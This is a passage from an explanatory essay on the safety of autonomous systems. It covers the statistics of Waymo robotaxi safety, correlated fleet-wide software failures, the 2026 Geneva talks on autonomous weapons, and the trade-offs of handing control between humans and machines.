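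The calculation also assumes that the fleet's software stays the same. Waymo combines miles from all its software versions, but a new version can behave differently, as happened when one made cars drive past school buses. The totals for March and June 2026 imply that the fleet drives roughly 50 million miles a quarter, so it needs about 15 months to drive 250 million. At that rate, a company that updates its software every few months will never drive that far with one version.

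Miles driven before an update are still useful evidence, because most of the driving stays the same. The formula doesn't show how much of that record still applies, so someone has to judge it.

Engineers can get evidence sooner from less severe crashes. In Waymo's baseline, human drivers have 0.21 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles, so about 14 million miles without one would be enough to show that a new version is no worse. The fleet drives that far in about a month. This works only if whatever reduces serious injuries also reduces deaths. In explaining its categories, Waymo notes that a technology could produce few serious injuries but many deaths.

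Waymo has also simulated how its software would have handled fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. Such simulations can be run without waiting for more deaths, but they test the software on mistakes that people make, and the software may make different ones.

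In ordinary driving on mapped city streets, Waymo's taxis injure far fewer people than human drivers do. Mainly for that reason, it is reasonable to believe that they also kill fewer. But the record doesn't cover another company's taxis, or Waymo's on a snowy motorway.

### One fault in thousands of machines

A low average accident rate doesn't rule out a catastrophe. In June 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). A software update can give every car in a fleet that size the same flaw on the same day, which wouldn't happen with 4,000 human drivers.

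In a hypothetical fleet of 4,000 cars, each car has a separate one in 4,000 chance of killing somebody in a given year. The fleet kills one person a year on average and almost never more than six. In a second fleet of the same size, there is a one in 4,000 chance each year that a bad update makes every car kill somebody. This fleet also kills one person a year on average, but it kills nobody for thousands of years and then 4,000 people at once.

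There is good reason to prefer the fleet whose cars fail separately, even though the two fleets are equal on average and expose each person in the city to the same risk. People can learn from the first few deaths and correct the cars, while a simultaneous failure leaves no time for this. They can also measure the risk of separate failures from experience, whereas confirming that a disaster happens less than once in 4,000 years would take 12,000 years without one, by the 3/*n* rule.

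For risks like this, people have to rely on the design of the system. A company can install an update in 50 cars first, then in 500, and stop if something goes wrong. This would make a fleet-wide disaster much less likely, although a fault that appears only on the first icy morning of winter could still get through.

Robot taxis can probably pass this version of the rule, since a single crash rarely kills more than a few people and the company can stop the rest of the fleet. A learned controller that can open the gates of a large dam fails it, because one mistake could cause a deadly flood. Step 6 is most convincing for machines like that. But it should still permit an automatic system that can only close the gates, if closing them is safe, because waiting for a person to do it could also cause a flood.

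### Weapons and the Geneva conference

A weapon is designed to be able to kill, so a rule against fatal consequences would forbid every autonomous weapon aimed at people. One could instead ask whether such weapons kill fewer people by mistake than soldiers do. Many governments and campaigners think a person should control the use of force even if the answer is yes.

States discuss autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and works by consensus, so a few states can block an agreement. The convention's review conference in Geneva ended on November 21, 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to the legal news site Jurist. Instead, a group of government experts will draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding.

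The main positions were these:

- **The United States** preferred voluntary norms to immediate treaty prohibitions.
- **Russia** raised procedural objections and argued that the existing law of war already covers autonomous weapons. It referred to an earlier paper in which it had asked for a balance between humanitarian concerns and states' defence interests.
- **Treaty supporters**, led by Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama, wanted a binding protocol. Most of the governments taking part held that the existing law was not designed for automated targeting.
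- **The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC)** wants binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control" over the use of force, and regretted the outcome.

Before the conference, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warned that failing to act would leave civilians dangerously exposed. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) urged states to act during the conference. Three days after it ended, the ICRC's president told the UN Security Council that no technology of war should put the fighting beyond human control (Spoljaric 2026, in *ICRC president*).

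The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called the compromise a significant step forward. The Stop Killer Robots coalition criticised it in *RevCon Press release Sat 21st* as a diluted mandate that delays a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The coalition counted 98 states that support a binding instrument or are open to one, but "open to" may include governments that would settle for much less. The same consensus rule could block a treaty in 2028.

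Russia is right that the law of war already applies to autonomous weapons. For example, an army may not attack civilians with any weapon. But this doesn't settle how much a commander must know about a machine-learning system before she launches it, or how long she may leave it to choose targets. New rules could settle both questions, with or without a ban.

Campaigners also have an objection that better sensors can't remove. Stop Killer Robots uses the term "digital dehumanisation" for the way technology can reduce people's value. The strongest form of the objection is that someone about to be killed is owed another person's judgement, which a machine matching her to a pattern doesn't provide. Even a machine that identified soldiers perfectly would still shoot the bathing soldier whom a human might have spared.

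Opponents of this objection can reply that gunners have never judged their victims in this way either, since they shell a position without knowing who is there. The objection concerns human dignity, so it doesn't apply to weapons that shoot down incoming rockets. At most, it supports a ban on weapons aimed at people.

Suppose soldiers wrongly kill civilians in ten out of 1,000 attacks and an autonomous weapon does so in two. Insisting on a human decision then means accepting eight more attacks that wrongly kill civilians. It is hard to see how anyone could justify this to the families of the dead by appealing to the dignity of enemy soldiers, who may die in either case. A defender could reply that making killing easier will lead to more attacks, so the number wouldn't stay at 1,000. This is a serious objection, but unlike the appeal to dignity, it rests on a prediction about the number of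 deaths and therefore depends on the error rate.

Nobody has shown that autonomous weapons make fewer mistakes than humans, and it would be very hard to show. To establish an error rate below one in 100, an army would need about 300 attacks without a mistake, and somebody outside the army would have to find out who died in each. The enemy would also adapt, for example by moving soldiers in civilian lorries, and the earlier record would then be of little use. Supporters of strict limits therefore have a good case today even if their argument about dignity fails.

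### Whether semi-autonomous machines are better

Gonzalez Fabre and colleagues think semi-autonomous systems are generally preferable to fully autonomous ones. People are flexible, have professional experience and can see a problem in its wider context, while machines calculate better and don't get tired or upset. A system that combines the two could avoid the mistakes each tends to make alone.

The combination only helps if the handover works. Suppose a car meets 100 dangerous problems per million miles and detects 90 of them. It can either hand control to a person or stop by itself:

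- *person takes over and fails 5% of the time: 10 + 90 × 0.05 = 14.5 failures*
- *car stops by itself and fails 2% of the time: 10 + 90 × 0.02 = 11.8 failures*

The numbers are invented, but they show what the preference depends on. If the person is reading a novel until the car calls her, the ten undetected problems are the same in both cases, so handing over is better only if she is less likely to fail than the car's own emergency stop. In city traffic, with a few seconds to look up and understand the scene, she may well be at least as likely to fail.

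She could catch some of the ten if she watched the road all the time, but she would then be doing the kind of monitoring that went wrong in Tempe in 2018. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) warns of the same problem in partly automated cars now on sale. We can't tell from raw crash counts whether these cars are more dangerous than robot taxis. Most of the reports on partial automation concern Teslas, and *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* attributes this more to the size of the fleet than to a higher risk per mile.

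The Madrid paper recognises that operators may become less attentive as a learning machine improves, which would raise the person's 5% failure rate in the calculation. The paper also cites Shlomo Zilberstein's distinction between systems whose design takes human actions into account and systems that start again from whatever situation the person leaves them in. With the second kind, the person has to make sure the machine can cope before giving back control, which adds another chance of failure.

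Handing control from a person to a machine is often safer than the reverse. The paper mentions cars in which an automatic system takes over when the driver has fallen asleep and the car is about to leave the road. Such a system can react in a fraction of a second and has only one simple task. According to the paper, these systems are usually fully programmed emergency mechanisms, so engineers can also understand them more easily than a learned controller.

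People can help more when the machine can wait for them. Waymo says remote assistance is part of the reason it has been able to expand safely. The crash statistics therefore describe taxis with human help available, and nobody outside the company knows what they would be without it. They support leaving steering and braking to the machine, but they don't show that the taxis could operate without that help.

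Unlike a taxi, an aeroplane in flight can't stop and wait if its controller fails. If there is no second controller, a pilot who fails 5% of the time is far better than no pilot. The case for keeping a pilot on board is therefore much stronger than the case for keeping a driver in a taxi.
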